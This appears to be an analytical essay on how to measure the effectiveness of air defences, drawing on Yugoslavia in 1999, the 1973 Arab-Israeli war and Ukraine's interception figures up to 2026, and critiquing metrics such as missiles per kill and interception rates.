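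NATO crews fired 743 HARMs in reply, about a third of the number used against Iraq, and Kopp judges that they did very little damage. Lambeth reports that well over half were pre-emptive, fired at a suspected site in case its radar came on. Waiting for a radar to come on before firing was usually too slow to protect an aircraft, because the Serb missile would arrive before the HARM was on its way. Even a hit might destroy only the radar vehicle, since the HARM's warhead is too small to destroy the launchers around it.

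Counting destroyed radars probably understates the value of the HARM, as with the Shrike in Vietnam, because the missile was also meant to keep radars off while the bombers passed. But keeping the radars off also protected the batteries. According to the Defense Department, NATO destroyed 67 percent of the SA-2 battalions and 70 percent of the SA-3 battalions, but only 10 percent of the SA-6 batteries.

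The low number of kills therefore did not mean that NATO had beaten the defence. Werrell notes that the Serbs were firing as many missiles in the last days as in the first, so NATO kept its aircraft above 15,000 feet throughout and kept sending large numbers of escorts and jammers. In Iraq in 1991, by contrast, pilots flew lower and needed less support once the defences had collapsed. An attacker has probably suppressed the defence if it drops such precautions, but not if it still needs them on the last day.

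Flying higher made bombing less accurate. In the 1991 war, F-16s that could put unguided bombs within 30 feet of their targets in peacetime training missed by about 200 feet from medium altitude. Using aircraft as suppression escorts over Yugoslavia left fewer to attack targets, although Lambeth points out that this mattered less than it might have because NATO had approved so few targets at any one time.

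The Serbs shot down two aircraft in some 10,500 combat sorties and did not stop NATO from hitting its main military and civilian targets, so none of this means that they were winning. General Wesley Clark, who commanded the operation, said afterwards that a lesser force would have lost scores of aircraft (Kozaryn 1999, *Serbs Put Up Tough Fight, U.S. Commanders Say*). Clark had reason to praise his own airmen, but his claim fits the other evidence that losses were low partly because NATO put so much into preventing them.

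### When both sides choose well

In the cases so far, one side has changed its tactics while the other has not. If both keep adjusting, a device can matter a great deal and still barely change average success rates. Economists have measured this in football penalty kicks, which take a fraction of a second, so neither the kicker nor the goalkeeper can wait to see what the other does.

Ignacio Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals Play Minimax*, collected 1,417 penalties from professional matches. A kicker has a natural side, which for a right-footed player is his own left. The share of kicks that scored depended heavily on whether the goalkeeper guessed correctly:

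| | Goalkeeper dives to the kicker's natural side | Goalkeeper dives to the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to the natural side | 69.9% | 92.9% |
| Kick to the other side | 95.0% | 58.3% |

A kicker who always chose his natural side would soon find the goalkeeper waiting there. His best policy is to mix the two so that the goalkeeper gains nothing by favouring either. If he kicks to his natural side with probability x, the goalkeeper concedes equally often on both dives when

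69.9x + 95.0(1 - x) = 92.9x + 58.3(1 - x),

which gives x = 0.61. The same calculation for the goalkeeper gives 58 percent of dives to the natural side. The players came remarkably close, with 60 percent of kicks and 58 percent of dives going that way. Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose had reached a similar conclusion in 2002 from 459 penalties in the French and Italian leagues.

With these mixtures, about 80 percent of kicks score whichever side the kicker picks. Someone who compared scoring rates for the two sides would find no difference and might decide that direction doesn't matter, even though a correct guess by the goalkeeper cuts the scoring rate by 23 to 37 percentage points.

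Now suppose goalkeepers train until kicks to the natural side score only 50 percent of the time, instead of 70, when the goalkeeper guesses correctly. Kickers respond by going to their natural side 46 percent of the time instead of 61, so the overall scoring rate falls by just five points, to 74 percent. Most of the evidence that the training worked is therefore in the kickers' choice of side.

A jammer can work the same way. Suppose pilots may leave it on or off, and a missile crew has to decide before launch whether to track the aircraft's echo or aim at the jamming. The kill probabilities are invented:

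| | Crew tracks the echo | Crew aims at the jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Jammer on | 2% | 10% |
| Jammer off | 10% | 0% |

The pilots' best mixture is to jam on five flights in nine, and the missile crew's is to track the echo in five engagements in nine. An aircraft that the crew fires on then has a 5.6 percent chance of being shot down, whether its jammer is on or off. Without any jammers, the crew would always track the echo and succeed 10 percent of the time, so having them cuts the risk by almost half. Comparing flights with the jammer on and off would show no benefit. To see the reduction in the record, an analyst would need to know both sides' choices in each engagement, or compare the results with those from a period before the jammer or from flights whose jammers failed without the missile crew knowing.

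The argument assumes that each side knows roughly what works. A goalkeeper knows within a second whether he made the save, but North Vietnamese crews believed they had destroyed 31 B-52s when the Americans had lost about half that many. The crews were therefore choosing between methods on bad evidence, and might have switched to a worse one because it produced more false claims.

Commanders may also forbid the best mixture of tactics. For the first three nights over Hanoi, Strategic Air Command in Omaha sent the B-52s along the same route at the same heights. Drenkowski thinks the turn they made after bombing was left over from nuclear training, where it took the bomber away from the blast. After planners on Guam took over most of the planning, 120 bombers attacked on 26 December along four approach routes within 15 minutes. Two were lost, compared with six of 72 on the third night. Over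 Yugoslavia, the F-117s had flown much the same routes for four nights when one was shot down. Lambeth explains that NATO's commander had banned flights over Bosnia, which left few alternatives. We can't infer from either loss rate how the aircraft would have fared with a free choice of route.

A battery can also save missiles for later raids, and each one it fires leaves it with one fewer. The North Vietnamese had almost none left by 29 December, and the last two nights of B-52 raids passed without a loss. A calculation that treats each engagement as a separate game would give the bomber crews the same chance of survival on those nights as on any other.

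## Matching the measure to the purpose of the air defence: the 1973 war

The purpose of an air defence determines what a battery should save its missiles for. Egypt's aim in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war is well documented, and its results look poor or good depending on whether the measure fits that aim.

On 6 October 1973, Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal into the Sinai while Syrian tanks attacked on the Golan Heights. Israel had occupied both areas in the 1967 war, when its aircraft destroyed the Egyptian and Syrian air forces and then attacked the retreating armies almost unopposed. According to the CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975), the main lesson Egypt and Syria drew from 1967 was that they had to stop the Israeli air force.

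By October 1973, Egypt had about 60 missile units along the canal, half of them SA-2s. The rest were SA-3s, which could hit lower-flying aircraft than the SA-2 could, and mobile SA-6s, which Israel had no equipment to jam. Over 2,000 guns stood among them, and many soldiers carried SA-7s. The missiles could reach 15 nautical miles (28 km) or more beyond the canal, so the crossing force could fight under their cover. The CIA judged the defences by how well they protected that force.

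### About 1,000 missiles for some 20 aircraft

Egypt did badly on missiles per kill. Weapons and Warfare reports that the Egyptians fired about 1,000 of the larger missiles and 4,000 to 8,000 SA-7s, and probably shot down 20 to 25 Israeli aircraft with missiles of all kinds. It puts the rate at about 40 larger missiles and 150 SA-7s per aircraft downed, against a Soviet expectation of 5 to 10 missiles.

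That calculation divides both missile counts by the same 20 to 25 aircraft, so it counts every kill twice. It also uses the most favourable ends of the ranges. Dividing 4,000 SA-7s by 25 aircraft gives 160 missiles per aircraft, but dividing 8,000 by 20 gives 400.

The CIA's table of losses helps separate the two kinds of missile. Over both fronts, it attributes 40 Israeli losses to the larger missiles, four to the SA-7 and six to missiles and guns together. Even if all four SA-7 kills were Egyptian, Egypt fired at least 1,000 SA-7s per kill. The larger missiles would then have downed between 16 and 25 aircraft, one for every 40 to 63 missiles fired.

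So the larger missiles did about as well as North Vietnam's SA-2s, which by American counts took 57 missiles per kill in 1967 and 60 in Linebacker I. The Soviet expectation of 5 to 10 missiles per kill is much closer to North Vietnam's own claim of about six. If Soviet planners based their figure on such claims, crews were unlikely to meet it. At the expected rate, 1,000 missiles would have downed 100 to 200 aircraft, and Israel lost 109 in the whole war, from all causes and on both fronts.

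The launch counts need checking before anyone relies on them. The post is unsigned, and its text probably comes from *Arabs at War* (2002), Kenneth Pollack's book on the military effectiveness of Arab states, so the book's notes may cite the original source. At least one other number in the post looks wrong. It gives Israeli aircraft an average of nearly four sorties a day each, which for 354 aircraft over 18 days would be about 25,000 sorties, but the CIA's figures imply about 11,200.

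The ratio also depends on which targets count. Weapons and Warfare estimates that Egyptian missiles and guns brought down 35 to 45 Israeli aircraft and 45 to 60 of Egypt's own. If missiles accounted for the same share of both, slightly over half, they destroyed 45 to 59 aircraft in all, which would mean about 20 larger missiles fired for each aircraft downed on either side. An engineer testing whether the missile can hit aircraft would include the Egyptian ones, while a general would count them as losses.

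Some missiles were also fired at unmanned targets. Meyer, in *Missiles and Aircraft*, reports that an Israeli target drone drew 32 missiles and still returned. If those were larger missiles fired by Egypt, that one drone accounted for about 3 percent of the total and raised the number of missiles fired per aircraft downed without protecting or endangering anyone.

### Aircraft lost per 100 sorties

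In the 1973 war, Israel lost 51 aircraft on the Egyptian front in about 8,400 sorties, a loss rate of 0.61 percent. The CIA puts this at less than half the Israeli rate for 1967, although Egypt now had nearly three times as many guns and more than six times as many missiles. The Egyptians downed 14 aircraft in the first two days, compared with 15 on the first day of the 1967 war, when they were taken by surprise. The CIA called the Egyptian performance "dismal" by this measure.

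The average conceals a sharp change after four days:

| Egyptian front, 1973 | Sorties | Aircraft lost | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 9 October | 1,897 | 32 | 1.69% |
| 10 October to the end of the war | about 6,500 | 19 | 0.29% |
| Whole war | about 8,400 | 51 | 0.61% |

In those first days the Israelis were trying to destroy the bridges that carried Egyptian tanks and supplies over the canal, and Egypt had placed heavy defences around them for that reason. On 10 October the Israelis gave up on the bridges, and their loss rate fell by more than four fifths. They had largely stopped attacking what the missiles were protecting, as Egypt wanted, but the loss rates alone might suggest that they had found an answer to the missiles.

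The sortie count for each front is partly an estimate. The CIA knew that Israel flew 75 percent of its ground-attack sorties against Egypt, but not how it divided its air patrols between the fronts, so it assumed the same share. It also considered a share of only 58 percent for the patrols. Its other figures imply roughly 3,900 patrol sorties in all. With 58 percent of them on the Egyptian front, the loss rate there would rise from 0.61 to about 0.66 percent, and the rate on the Syrian front would fall from 1.8 to about 1.5 percent. The conclusions hold under either assumption, but the loss rates are not reliable to the second decimal place.

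The comparison with 1967 can also mislead. Meyer cites a fall from four aircraft lost per 100 sorties in 1967 to one in 1973. But the CIA gives 3.9 percent as the rate for the first and worst day of the 1967 war, so Meyer may be comparing one day's rate with the average for a whole war. Total Israeli losses more than doubled, from 46 in 1967 to over 100 in 1973, because the second war was longer and Israel flew far more sorties.

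### What brought the Israeli aircraft down

Shortly after the ceasefire, an American team went to Israel to check the country's equipment losses and decide what to replace. *The Yom Kippur War and the Shaping of the United States Air Force* (Doyle, 2019) reproduces the team's survey of the two main attack aircraft, the F-4 and the smaller, slower A-4.

| Cause of loss | F-4 | A-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 9 | 29 |
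| Guns | 9 | 12 |
| Missiles and guns together | 2 | 3 |
| Enemy aircraft | 3 | no data |
| Unknown | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 32 | 53 |

Missiles alone account for 38 of the 85 Israeli losses, or 45 percent. If they also caused all the shared and unknown losses, the figure rises to 72 percent. Over North Vietnam it was only 19 percent. The higher Israeli figure could mean that the newer missiles were better, or that Israeli pilots spent more time at heights where missiles could reach them. Israeli combat reports suggest that missiles also indirectly caused some of the gun losses, because pilots had flown low to avoid the missiles.

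Kopp argues that in this war, too, missiles forced aircraft down into the range of guns. He puts Israeli losses at 303 aircraft, which he describes as a public Israeli claim, and attributes 40 to missiles and most of the rest to guns. But Israel began the war with 354 combat aircraft, and it could hardly have lost 303 and still flown some of its heaviest days of attacks at the end. With the CIA's total of 109, the larger missiles shot down 40 aircraft and guns 31. Missiles probably pushed some aircraft into gunfire in 1973, but the loss counts don't show that this happened on the scale Kopp suggests.

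The survey also records damage, which matters most for the SA-7. The missile homed on the hot exhaust, and its small warhead usually damaged the tail. Twenty-six A-4s returned with SA-7 damage, while the CIA counts four aircraft of all types as lost to it. The Israelis lengthened the A-4's tailpipe so that a hit would do its damage farther from the engine. The SA-7 would rate better on missiles per hit than on missiles per kill, but still poorly, since several thousand missiles were fired for some 30 hits.

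The F-4 loss rate appears to have fallen sharply during the war. On 7 October the F-4s flew 187 sorties and lost seven aircraft, or 3.7 percent, and 16 more came back damaged. From 15 to 19 October they flew 890 sorties and lost two, or 0.2 percent. Both rates are uncertain because so few aircraft were lost, but the ranges that allow for chance (1.5 to 7.7 percent for 7 October and 0.03 to 0.8 percent for 15 to 19 October) do not overlap.

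Doyle attributes the improvement to the destruction or retreat of Egyptian missile units after Israeli troops crossed the canal on the night of 15 October. That probably explains part of it, but the two periods differ in other ways. Doyle also reports that six of the F-4 losses on 7 October came from a single operation against Syrian missile sites. The crews had outdated positions for the SA-6s and no jamming helicopters, and they destroyed one battery. The comparison is therefore between a botched attack on Syrian defences and a week in mid-October when most Israeli flying was over Egypt.

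Loss rates differed greatly between the fronts. On 17 October, A-4s flew 155 sorties over the Egyptian front without a loss and nine over the Syrian front, where they lost two. They flew only four more sorties there in the next three days.

The sources also disagree about the later period. Doyle uses the American survey's figure of four aircraft lost on the Egyptian front between 16 October and the end of the war. The CIA counts six on 18 October alone, in 263 attack sorties, and none in 357 the next day. If every sortie on those two days had carried the same risk, the chance of all six losses falling on the 18th would have been less than 1 percent. The CIA's explanation, that the targets and tactics differed, is more likely than luck.

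### Damage prevented

An air defence that exists to protect an army can succeed without shooting anything down. The quantity to estimate is

damage prevented = damage expected without the defence - damage that occurred.

Suppose that attacking aircraft would fly 1,000 sorties against an army with no air defence and destroy an average of half a vehicle per sortie, or 500 in all. If the army has missiles and guns, the aircraft fly only 600 sorties because they avoid the most dangerous areas, and they destroy only a fifth of a vehicle per sortie, or 120 in all, because they bomb from higher up. The defence has saved 380 vehicles, but if it shot down six aircraft, the loss rate is 1 percent and looks unimpressive.

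The first term is hard to estimate because nobody can observe how the war would have gone without the defence. The CIA had little direct information and relied on indirect evidence. The canal bridges kept working, and convoys jammed together at their approaches often escaped attack, although they were ideal targets. Israeli pilots found that they could cope with the defences above 10,000 feet (3,000 m), where the guns could not reach them and they had time to dodge an SA-6, but bombing from there while dodging was much less accurate. They almost never strafed or dropped napalm, both of which require a long, low approach. They also could not circle over the battlefield to look for targets or direct artillery, as they had in 1967.

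On this evidence the CIA concluded, with several qualifications, that the Egyptian defences had achieved considerable success. Photographs from 1973 rarely show roads lined with burnt vehicles like those of 1967, but the Egyptians were now dug in and spread out, so the same weight of bombing would have left less to photograph. Israeli aircraft could also break through when Israel wanted a target badly enough. They destroyed most of Bur Fu'ad, a town at the northern end of the canal, and hit many missile sites.

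The last four days of the war also allow something close to a controlled comparison, because the same air force was fighting the same enemy army on both sides of the canal. Israeli aircraft attacked the Egyptian Third Army heavily. Its units east of the canal, where missiles and guns still covered them, kept their organisation and about 200 working tanks. West of the canal, where Israeli ground troops had destroyed many missile units, the air force gave its own troops excellent support. But Israeli soldiers there were also pinning Egyptian units down with fire before calling in aircraft, which would have made the bombing more effective whether or not there were missiles nearby.

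The battle of 14 October is weaker evidence for the same point than it seems. Egypt lost at least 200 tanks in a day when they advanced beyond the missiles' cover, but according to the CIA, enemy tanks hit 90 percent of the Arab tanks destroyed in the war. Even in 1967 aircraft had not destroyed enough armour to affect the outcome. The missiles more likely saved trucks, bridges and exposed troops.

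A case from the Second World War gives a cleaner estimate. Britain had put anti-aircraft guns on some merchant ships in the Mediterranean, and officials debated whether the guns were worth it, since they shot down the attacker in only about 4 percent of attacks. Philip Morse and George Kimball, who did operations research for the US Navy during the war, describe in *Methods of Operations Research* (1951) how analysts instead compared the ships that fired with those that did not. In low-level attacks, about 13 percent of bombs hit when the ship did not fire and 8 percent when it did. Aircraft sank 25 percent of the ships that did not fire and 10 percent of those that did.

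Per 100 attacks, the guns downed about four aircraft and saved about 15 ships. They may have saved fewer than 15, because some ships may not have fired because they were surprised, and a surprised ship is easier to hit even if it fires. The estimate is still much more reliable than any for 1973, because the analysts could count the sinkings and compare attacks with and without gunfire.

Conversely, a defence can shoot down aircraft efficiently and still let damage through. Israel's Hawk missiles shot down 22 Arab aircraft in 32 engagements, and Israeli guns shot down 78 more. Yet Egyptian aircraft and artillery killed at least 35 Israeli engineers and wounded 150 at the canal crossing, and Egyptian air attacks disrupted work at a tank repair depot. Air attack caused 266 of the 2,900 Israeli casualties in one survey. Judging the Hawk's value would require an estimate of how many more casualties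 air attack would have caused without it.

### Why Syria shot down aircraft at three times the rate

Syria had fewer weapons than Egypt but downed as many aircraft, from a third of the sorties. The CIA's figures for the two fronts are:

| | Egypt | Syria |
|---|---|---|
| Missile battalions | about 130 | about 37 |
| Anti-aircraft guns | about 2,750 | 1,900 |
| Battlefield area the missiles covered (square nautical miles) | 3,700 | 1,800 |
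| Israeli aircraft lost | 51 | 51 |
| Loss rate | 0.61% | 1.80% |
| Attack sorties per missile site attacked | 116 | 70 |

The CIA found no sign of a difference in training that would explain why the Syrian crews appeared to do better, and it ruled out equipment because both countries used the same Soviet types. Syria's missiles were not much more tightly packed, with 21 battalions per 1,000 square nautical miles against 16 near the canal, where Egypt had about 60 of its 130 battalions. The Golan's hills and valleys even gave attacking pilots more cover than the flat ground along the canal.

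The CIA's main explanation is that Israel had less choice about where to fly over Syria than over Egypt. The Syrian attack came close to Israeli towns, so the Israeli command decided to defeat Syria first while containing Egypt. Israeli aircraft had to fly within the area the missiles covered to cut Syrian tanks off from the infantry and supplies behind them. Over Egypt, they could usually keep to the edges of the defended zone.

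The timing of the losses supports this. By the end of 13 October the Israelis had flown 84 percent of their attack sorties against Syria and suffered 84 percent of their losses there, so the danger per sortie was about the same before and after that date. Over Egypt they suffered the first 80 percent of their losses in the first 54 percent of their attack sorties. Later sorties there were therefore about 70 percent less dangerous than earlier ones.

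Israeli loss rates also rose when aircraft went deep into the Egyptian zone. In raids there on six days between 14 and 20 October, 1.56 percent of F-4 attack sorties ended in a loss, compared with 0.67 percent for F-4s on that front over the whole war.

A loss rate thus depends on both how dangerous the defence is and how much danger the attacker will accept. If Syria's defences had been so deadly that Israel kept its aircraft away, the loss rate would have been zero. Attackers choose which risks to take, much as defenders choose which shots to take, so a high loss rate may reflect what was at stake on the ground.

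The CIA thought Syria's air defences had probably prevented damage as well as Egypt's. Israeli aircraft helped to keep Syrian tanks and infantry apart in the first two days, but had no major effect on the ground fighting after that. Syria nevertheless lost the ground it had taken within days, while Egypt still held part of the east bank of the Suez Canal at the ceasefire. The defences were about equally good at keeping aircraft off the troops, so the different outcomes came from how the armies fought on the ground.

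### Virtual attrition

An air defence can make the attacker waste effort without shooting anything down, a loss analysts call virtual attrition. An aircraft that escorts a bomber when it could have been bombing is lost to the attack for that day, just as if it were under repair. An aircraft is partly lost if it bombs from too high to hit much, or if it attacks a minor target because the important one is too well defended.

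One way to estimate it is to compare the useful attacks a force makes with those it would make if the defence were absent. Let r be the number of support sorties flown for each attack sortie, and b the number that would be needed anyway, for example to protect the bombers from enemy fighters. Let a be the effect of one attack compared with an attack on the same target without a defence, and t the value of the targets attacked compared with those the attacker would have chosen. The share of the force's potential that remains is then

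(1 + b) / (1 + r) × a × t,

and virtual attrition is one minus that share.

The quoted ratio for Linebacker I is 3.4 support sorties per attack sortie, though it depends on which flights count as support. At that ratio, 100 of every 440 sorties were attacks. If the Americans would have needed one support sortie per attack even without missiles and radar-guided guns, the same 440 sorties could have included 220 attacks, so the defences removed 55 percent of the force's attacks. If the remaining attacks were also only three quarters as effective, because crews bombed from higher altitude, the defences removed 66 percent of the force's bombing effect.

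The result is sensitive to b, the number of support sorties per attack sortie that the Americans would have needed without the defences, which nobody measured. If b was zero, virtual attrition from support flights alone is 77 percent, and if it was two, 32 percent. Sorting the support flights by purpose could narrow this range. Aircraft that laid chaff or attacked radars were there because of the missiles, while fighter escorts were there mainly because of the MiGs, and tankers because the bases were far away. It also matters whether the support aircraft could have dropped bombs. An F-4 that laid chaff could have, but an EB-66 full of jammers could not, so the saving from doing without it would come only later, when the money was spent on something else.

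Virtual and real attrition can be compared by counting both in sorties. Missiles downed one American aircraft per 1,600 sorties in Linebacker I. If each aircraft would otherwise have flown another 100 sorties, the Americans lost about 6 future sorties for every 100 they flew. The figure of 100 is a guess, but it would have to be several times larger for the shootdowns to take away as many sorties as the support flights did.

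The records for 1973 allow only part of the calculation. The table above shows that Israel attacked one missile site for every 116 attack sorties over Egypt and every 70 over Syria, or roughly 47 attacks on sites in Egypt and 26 in Syria. Nobody can convert these counts into a share of the effort without knowing how many aircraft took part in each attack. The loss of accuracy from flying above 10,000 feet is also unmeasured.

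The Israeli army also had to deal with Egypt's missiles. Its tanks raided missile sites west of the canal to open the sky for the air force, according to their commander, General Avraham Adan, whom Doyle quotes. The CIA thought it likely that destroying missile and gun sites slowed the Israeli advance on the city of Suez. The advance was only half complete when the first ceasefire took effect on 22 October. A calculation confined to aircraft leaves out this delay, which may have been worth more to Egypt than shooting down several F-4s.

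### Counting the defender's costs

Missiles are only part of what an air defence costs, so missiles per kill is also an incomplete measure of price. If F is the cost of the radars, launchers and crews over the period, c the price of a missile, M the number fired and K the number of aircraft shot down, then

cost per kill = (F + cM) / K = F/K + cR,

where R is missiles per kill. Suppose a defence fires 1,000 missiles for 25 kills, so R is 40, and its equipment and crews cost as much as 2,000 missiles. Each kill then costs as much as 120 missiles. A defender who trained crews to fire half as often for the same kills would cut R in half, to 20, but would reduce the cost per kill only from 120 to 100.

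Cost per kill is a better guide than missiles per kill for someone deciding how to shoot down aircraft cheaply. It can still favour the wrong defence when the aim is protection. Take two defences that each cost 100 units, with every aircraft shot down worth 5 units to the defender:

| | Aircraft downed | Cost per kill | Value of aircraft downed | Damage prevented | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
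| Placed along the attackers' route home | 10 | 10 | 50 | 20 | -30 |
| Placed around the bridges | 4 | 25 | 20 | 90 | +10 |

The defence along the route home costs only 40% as much per kill, but the defender would be better off without it.

A full account for Egypt would also include the limits its air defences placed on its own army. Troops who stayed under the missiles could hold a strip about 10 to 15 km deep, and most of the missiles were slow to move. Egypt's aims in 1973 were limited and partly political, and the CIA thought it would settle for a modest gain on the far bank, so the restriction may have mattered little at first. For an army that meant to cross the whole Sinai, the same defences would have protected the first few kilometres and helped little beyond them.

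## Reading interception rates and hits per round in the wars since 2022

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's air defences have fired mostly at missiles and drones, not crewed aircraft. Russia loses an attacking missile whether or not anything hits it, so losses per sortie are not a useful measure. Officials instead quote the interception rate, the share of incoming missiles or drones that the defender reports destroyed. The attacker now tries to defeat the defender's own missile, called an interceptor.

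### Interceptors per incoming missile

Interceptors per incoming missile is the number of interceptors a crew fires divided by the number of incoming missiles it fires at. Crews largely decide this number in advance, because a ballistic missile falls at several times the speed of sound and there is rarely time to fire once, see the result and fire again.

By the same salvo formula as for the SA-2, a crew that fires n interceptors at every missile, each with an independent chance p, stops a share 1 - (1-p)^n of them and spends

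n / (1 - (1-p)^n)

interceptors on each missile it stops. Hoffmann (2025), in *What Happened to Ukraine's Ballistic Missile Defense?*, writes that a single shot from the newest interceptor for Patriot, the American system Ukraine relies on against ballistic missiles, reportedly succeeded 60 to 70 percent of the time before autumn 2025. With p at 65 percent:

| Interceptors fired at each missile | Missiles stopped | Interceptors per missile stopped |
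|---|---|---|
| One | 65% | 1.5 |
| Two | 88% | 2.3 |
| Three | 96% | 3.1 |

The number of interceptors used per missile stopped doubles from the first row to the last, even though each interceptor is just as likely to hit and far fewer missiles get through. Most of the extra interceptors arrive after another has already hit the missile. A crew with time to fire a second interceptor only after the first missed would also stop 88 percent of missiles, but would use 1.5 interceptors per missile stopped, the same as if it fired only one at each missile.

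Firing two interceptors at each missile is better when there are enough for all of them, but when interceptors are scarce, firing one at each stops more. With 40 interceptors against 40 missiles, one each stops 26, while two at half of them stops about 18. Europe is far from having enough to fire two each. Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIV*, cites Hoffmann's estimate that European NATO states could obtain 400 to 500 Patriot interceptors and at most 100 European Aster interceptors a year. At two per target, that is enough for at most 300 ballistic missiles. Welsch puts Russian production of ballistic and hypersonic missiles at about 960 a year.

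Neither the interceptors fired nor the missiles engaged appear in Ukraine's public figures. The interception rate is the product of two things:

interception rate = share of missiles engaged × success per engagement.

An interception rate of 41 percent could mean that crews engaged 63 percent of the missiles with one interceptor each, or 47 percent with two each. If the rate then falls, the interceptors may be missing more often, or the crews may have run out of them. Hoffmann likewise objects that the published rates are of limited use without the number of attempted interceptions.

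### How decoys raise the interception rate

Decoys distort the rate in the opposite direction. Suppose Russia sends 100 attack drones and the defenders stop 80. The next night it sends 100 attack drones and 100 cheap decoys. The defenders stop 95 of the decoys but, with their attention divided, only 75 of the attack drones. The interception rate rises from 80 to 85 percent, even though 25 attack drones get through instead of 20.

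Decoys made up 40 to 50 percent of the long-range drones Russia sent in September 2025, according to Welsch in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol IX*. Most of the decoys were Gerberas, which carry much less explosive than the Shahed attack drones they accompany.

Counting decoys can also change the apparent trend. The total rose from more than 4,700 targets in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026) to more than 8,000 in its *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026). But the October missiles, Shaheds and decoys come to about 7,300, so the total passes 8,000 only if it also counts reconnaissance drones or Lancets, which are smaller attack drones. The September missiles and Shaheds come to about 4,800 without reconnaissance drones or Lancets. October also has a combined category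 of 4,455 Shaheds and decoys, while September's 2,722 are labelled as Shaheds alone. UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) gives the General Staff's count without decoys, 4,859 propeller and jet-powered Shaheds destroyed. The matching September figure is 4,657, if its label is accurate. On that basis the increase was about 4 percent, compared with about 70 percent in the ministry's totals.

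The ministry's overall rate is also a weak measure of missile defense because drones vastly outnumber missiles. Interfax-Ukraine's *Efficiency of Ukrainian air defense in April exceeds 88%* (2026) reports that Ukraine stopped 88.5 percent of everything Russia launched that month. Only about 48 of the 6,724 weapons were ballistic missiles, so the rate would have been about 89 percent if Ukraine had stopped all of them and about 88 percent if it had stopped none. Kossov's *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (2026) reports that the overall rate rose from 80.2 percent in December to 90 percent in March, even though the rate for ballistic missiles dropped from 40 to 30 percent in February.

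The overall interception rate also depends on the mix of drones. In the last full week of November 2026, Ukraine stopped 77 percent of the jet-powered Shaheds and 91 percent of the slower drones and decoys, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. Jet-powered Shaheds made up nearly 60 percent of the total, and the overall rate was 83 percent. If they had made up 20 percent, with the same interception rate for each type, the overall rate would have been 88 percent.

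One remedy is to count the weapons that got through and weight each by its explosive charge. The comparison below takes its June launch counts and rates from Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XVIII* (2026) and its July ones from Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XIX*.

| | June 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drones launched / not stopped | 5,744 / 571 | 4,861 / about 640 |
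| Cruise missiles launched / not stopped | 82 / about 17 | 253 / about 80 |
| Ballistic missiles launched / not stopped | 94 / about 55 | 123 / about 90 |
| Overall interception rate | 89% | about 84% |

Russia launched fewer weapons in July, and the overall interception rate fell by about five percentage points. Yet Welsch estimates that the explosive weight reaching Ukraine more than doubled, to about 87,000 kg, because the additional weapons that got through were mainly missiles. Explosive weight is only an approximate measure of damage, but it is a much closer one than the number of weapons launched.

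### Patriot against manoeuvring missiles

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles had reached 37 percent in August and dropped to 6 percent in September. According to Firstpost, the rates come from Ukrainian air force data compiled by the Centre for Information Resilience, a research group in London. Ukrainska Pravda's summary of the report, *Russia modified its missiles to evade Ukrainian air defence* (2025), says that Russia's truck-launched Iskander-M and aircraft-launched Kinzhal missiles had begun to fly a normal path and then dive steeply or swerve near the end.

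The table shows that drop and the months that followed. Most of the later figures come from the monthly monitor that data analyst Marcus Welsch compiles with Kyiv Dialogue and the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026).

| Month | Ballistic missiles launched | Share reported stopped |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | no figure | 37% or 44% |
| September 2025 | about 32 | 6% |
| October 2025 | 108 | no figure |
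| November 2025 | 106 | about 25% |
| January 2026 | 76 | 40% |
| February 2026 | 118 | 30% |
| March 2026 | about 40 | 41% to 52% |
| April 2026 | 48 | 17% |
| May 2026 | 92 | 26% |
| June 2026 | 94 | 41% |
| July 2026 | 123 | 28% |
| September to late November 2026 | 248 to 331 | 8% to 11% |

Some of the rates are calculated from other figures. The November 2025 rate is the 26 Kinzhals, Iskander-Ms and North Korean KN-23s that UNN's *In November, air defense forces destroyed over 9.7 thousand enemy air targets* (2025) lists as destroyed, divided by the monitor's count of launches. The March 2026 rate is derived from the monitor's average of 37 percent for the first quarter. It is 41 percent if that average is the mean of the three monthly rates, and about 52 percent if it is the rate for all the quarter's missiles combined.

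The September low of 6 percent is based on about two interceptions out of 32, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1 to 21 percent. But if the true rate had still been 37 percent, the chance of stopping so few would have been less than one in 10,000, so the rate had almost certainly fallen.

The late manoeuvres are a less certain explanation than the headlines suggested. The US Defense Intelligence Agency had already reported them as a problem earlier that summer. According to Infostart's *Nagy csapás érte Ukrajnát a háborúban a Patriot rendszerek gyengülése miatt* (2025), the agency cited two attacks as examples. Ukraine shot down one of seven ballistic missiles on 28 June 2025 and brought down or diverted seven of 13 on 9 July. August, which came after these attacks, was the best month of the summer. If the manoeuvres caused the September collapse, Russia must have changed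 them again or used them much more widely.

Hoffmann thinks a steeper dive is at least plausible, since Russia could program it without altering the missile's hardware and it leaves the defenders less time. Alternatively, he suggests, Russia may have aimed more missiles at places no Patriot battery covered, such as the area just behind the front. Or crews short of interceptors may have been firing one per target instead of two or three, though he concedes that the shortage already existed in August. If each interceptor has a 65 percent chance of success, going from two to one would cut the success rate only from 88 to 65 percent, far too little to explain a fall from 37 to 6 percent. Britain's Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) also calls the causes unclear in its *Iskander*.

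### When interceptors run out

In summer 2026 the evidence for a shortage was much stronger. According to Kyiv Dialogue's monitor, in three large attacks aimed mainly at Kyiv, Ukraine stopped 44 percent of the ballistic missiles on 15 June, 17 percent on 2 July and none on 6 July. In the same attacks it stopped between 95 and 100 percent of the cruise missiles, which other systems can shoot down. The cruise missiles are a rough control group, because bad weather or poorly trained crews should have lowered the interception rate for them as well.

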